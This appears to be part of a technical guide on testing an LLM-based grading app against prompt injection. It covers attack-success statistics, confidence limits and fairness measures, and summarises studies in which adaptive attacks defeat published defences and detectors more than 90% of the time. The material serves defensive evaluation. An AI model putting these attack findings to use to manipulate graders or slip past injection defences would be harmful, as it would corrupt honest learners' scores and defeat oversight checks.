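These figures set a minimum for how often a useless manipulation would appear to work. If a student's five totals aren't all the same, at least four of the ten pairs of runs differ. With gpt-5-mini, 20 of the 23 students had differing totals, so at least 20/23 × 4/10, or 35%, of all pairs differ. If a tester picks a pair at random and treats one run, also chosen at random, as manipulated, that run will have the higher total in half of those cases, or at least 17% of the time. For gpt-4.1, the minimum is 7%. Scores for single answers would probably change less often than these totals for a whole assignment.

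Hajizada and colleagues attribute most of the difference to *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. They could set it to 0 for gpt-4.1, but the gpt-5 models they used required at least 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a test in which a model judged 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

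A temperature of 0 doesn't always remove the variation. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that a hosted model's output can change with how the provider groups requests or routes them through parts of the model. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured such changes in a model that answered test questions, using deterministic software to mark the answers. Restarting the unchanged model altered 24.56% of its texts and 1.38% of its marked results. Sending the same requests in a different order raised these figures to 29.00% and 1.72%.

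### A paired and repeated test

A fair test needs a baseline for how often scores rise by chance. The developer scores each original session several times and its manipulated version equally often, mixing the runs so that a change at the provider affects both. The developer also compares two batches of original scores. If 12% of sessions score higher in the second batch of originals and 15% score higher with the manipulation, most of the apparent successes are probably due to chance.

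*LongPIBench* (2026) also measures, as a baseline, how often a model does what the attacker wants when there is no attack. In one set of paper reviews, this happened 3% of the time without an injection and 100% of the time with each type of handwritten attack. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but it could explain many of the smaller effects that scoring studies report.

Repetition also makes the average score increase more precise. If repeated scores for one session have a standard deviation of s, and the developer scores each version n times, the standard error of the difference is

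s × √(2 / n)

With s at 3 points and n at 5, the standard error is 1.9 points, so a rise of 2 points in one session is weak evidence that the manipulation worked. Averaging over 40 sessions reduces the standard error to about 0.3 if the manipulation has the same effect on all of them. Adding sessions is usually more useful than adding runs, because it also shows whether a manipulation works only on certain kinds of answer.

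Averaging doesn't correct the attack success rate in the same way. Two averages of five scores are less likely to be exactly equal than two single scores, so a manipulation that has no effect can produce more rises, although each is smaller. The developer can set a minimum rise that counts as a success, such as 2 points, and should choose it before seeing the results.

### What zero successes prove

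In the notebook grader's injection test, none of the 18 manipulated answers raised gpt-4.1's scores. If every attack had the same true success rate p and the trials were independent, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)¹⁸. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15%

A grader that gives in to about one attack in seven could therefore still produce this result.

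| Independent trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 18 trials weren't independent, because they used six variants of each of three answers. With gpt-4.1-mini, all six attacks worked on one answer and none worked on the other two, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the answer. If only the three answers count as independent, the upper limit for gpt-4.1 is 63%. The true limit is probably between 15% and 63%, but three answers are too few to narrow it down.

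Repeating a run on the same answer doesn't solve this problem either. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, had two judge models grade the same 52 submissions four times each. It estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers 20,000 times, which keeps all the results for one paper together. The negotiation app's developer can resample whole sessions in the same way, so that ten manipulations of one conversation don't count as ten separate learners.

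All these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. With 299 independent trials of copied commands, a developer can estimate how well the app resists such commands, but not how it would handle a learner who invents a new kind of attack.

### Pass marks, accusations and honest scores

A defence can lower the attack success rate and still make the app less fair. The developer needs at least four other measures:

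| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Undeserved passes | Sessions that fail in their original form but pass with the manipulation |
| Wrongful fails | Honest sessions that deserve a pass but fail with the defence |
| False accusations | Honest learners whom the app flags as cheats |
| Change in honest scores | The average change and the largest changes |

The average score alone can hide wrongful fails. If a new warning lowers five of 100 honest sessions from 61 points to 57, the average falls by only 0.2 points, but five learners fail when they should have passed.

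Some of these errors occur without any defence, so the developer has to measure them before adding one. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. A developer who checked only the correlation would have missed this problem. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores using 100 human-graded essays reduced the wrongly failed share to 10%, but another 16% then passed wrongly. These percentages are approximate because the human scores contain errors too.

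False-alarm rates also need confidence limits. ResumeShield's detector flagged none of 32 honest résumés, but even if the résumés were independent, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9%. At 9%, an app with 1,000 honest learners would falsely accuse about 90 of them.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but these attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

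The automated attacks improved over repeated rounds of feedback, like the refined strings in the Michigan State study. Some versions used a language model to suggest changes, and others trained the attacking model on its results. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. These are some of the results for the automated attacks:

| Defence | Type | Success of the adaptive attack |
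|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the task after outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trained separation | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trained resistance to injected commands | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |

A fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors, as in the Michigan State grading study, but still missed most of the attacks. The contest participants defeated every defence they faced. On a subset of the tasks, they succeeded 100% of the time as a group, compared with 69% for the automated search.

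None of these experiments involved scoring, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers a lot of computing power. In the detector tests, the attacking program also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A student who submits one exam answer has none of these advantages. Learners with unlimited practice sessions have some of them, and hundreds of learners can share what they find.

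The developer should give testers the same number of attempts and the same feedback that learners get. Testers should know how the defence works, since learners may find out, and should record how many attempts each success took. They also need to score the best manipulation again on new sessions, because some of its apparent gain may be luck. If 20 messages that have no real effect each get one score, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will appear to gain about 5.6 points.

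Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it's secure. A successful attack is more informative, because it shows the developer what to fix or which points to move out of the model's control.

### The 2026 reassessment of fixed attacks

*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covered many more applications, but with fixed attacks. The researchers tried every combination of 37 applications, 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions, or 143,745 queries for each model. Thirty of the applications used real developers' prompts from customised versions of ChatGPT, and seven were standard laboratory tasks. None was a live product. A comparison between the two groups therefore depends on 37 prompts, however many queries the researchers ran.

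On Llama 3, attacks succeeded against the real prompts 32.04% of the time, compared with 11.86% for the laboratory tasks. On the newer GPT-5-mini, the figures were 28.3% and 6.62%. Cui and colleagues think the real applications were easier to redirect because many had no clear task. On Llama 3, a virtual-girlfriend chatbot was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 63.24% of the time, while attacks on a spam detector that could return only two labels succeeded 5.95% of the time.

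The spam detector looks more like a scoring model, but its low rate of successful attacks doesn't show that scoring is safe, because Cui and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the application carried out a different task. A spammer only needs the detector to return the wrong label, just as a learner only needs a higher score. *PIArena* (2026) also criticises tests with unrealistic goals, such as making a model print a set phrase, and replaces them with goals such as inserting advertisements. In a realistic test of the negotiation app, the attacker's goal would be an undeserved pass.

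A single average attack success rate can hide differences between models and between attacks, and it doesn't measure whether the model can still do its task. A warning in the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 29.87% to 24.33% on Llama 3, but from 19.25% to 6.25% on GPT-4o-mini. A detector called InjecGuard stopped nearly all attacks that used most of the 21 instructions, but missed more than 70% of attacks that used any of the other four. A learner who finds one of those four will keep using it. Encoding the outside text would rank first if only attacks were measured, because it reduced successful attacks on Llama 3 to 0.08%, but the model often couldn't decode the text and gave meaningless replies.

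StruQ allowed only 0.47% of the attacks in this study, but the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues beat it every time. The two teams used different tasks and goals, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who saw only the lower figure would have trusted the defence far too much.

### What to retest after a change

A new version of a model can change the scores given to honest work as well as the model's resistance to manipulation. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five. The largest shift was a drop of 133 points out of 1,000 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A proportional drop in the app's 40 judged points would lower learners' scores by about 5 points. One provider also withdrew a model during the study, so a developer may have to switch at short notice.

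Scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. Changing the prompt can also affect scores. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the order of the models from strictest to most lenient changed considerably in English but little in Portuguese.

| Change | What to repeat |
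|---|---|
| Model, version or temperature | Repeated honest runs, paired attacks, and pass and fail decisions |
| Prompt or criteria | The same tests, in every language the app accepts |
| Schema | The hostile stub with every new field, then the tests with the real model |
| Scoring code, weights or pass mark | The hostile stub, and decisions recalculated from saved labels |
| Filter or detector | False accusations, honest scores and a new adaptive attack |

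Testers should include earlier successful attacks in every retest, because a change can bring back a weakness the developer had fixed. They should also look for new attacks, since a defence that blocks the old ones may fail against a slightly different message. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the developer should also score the fixed set of honest sessions on a regular schedule.
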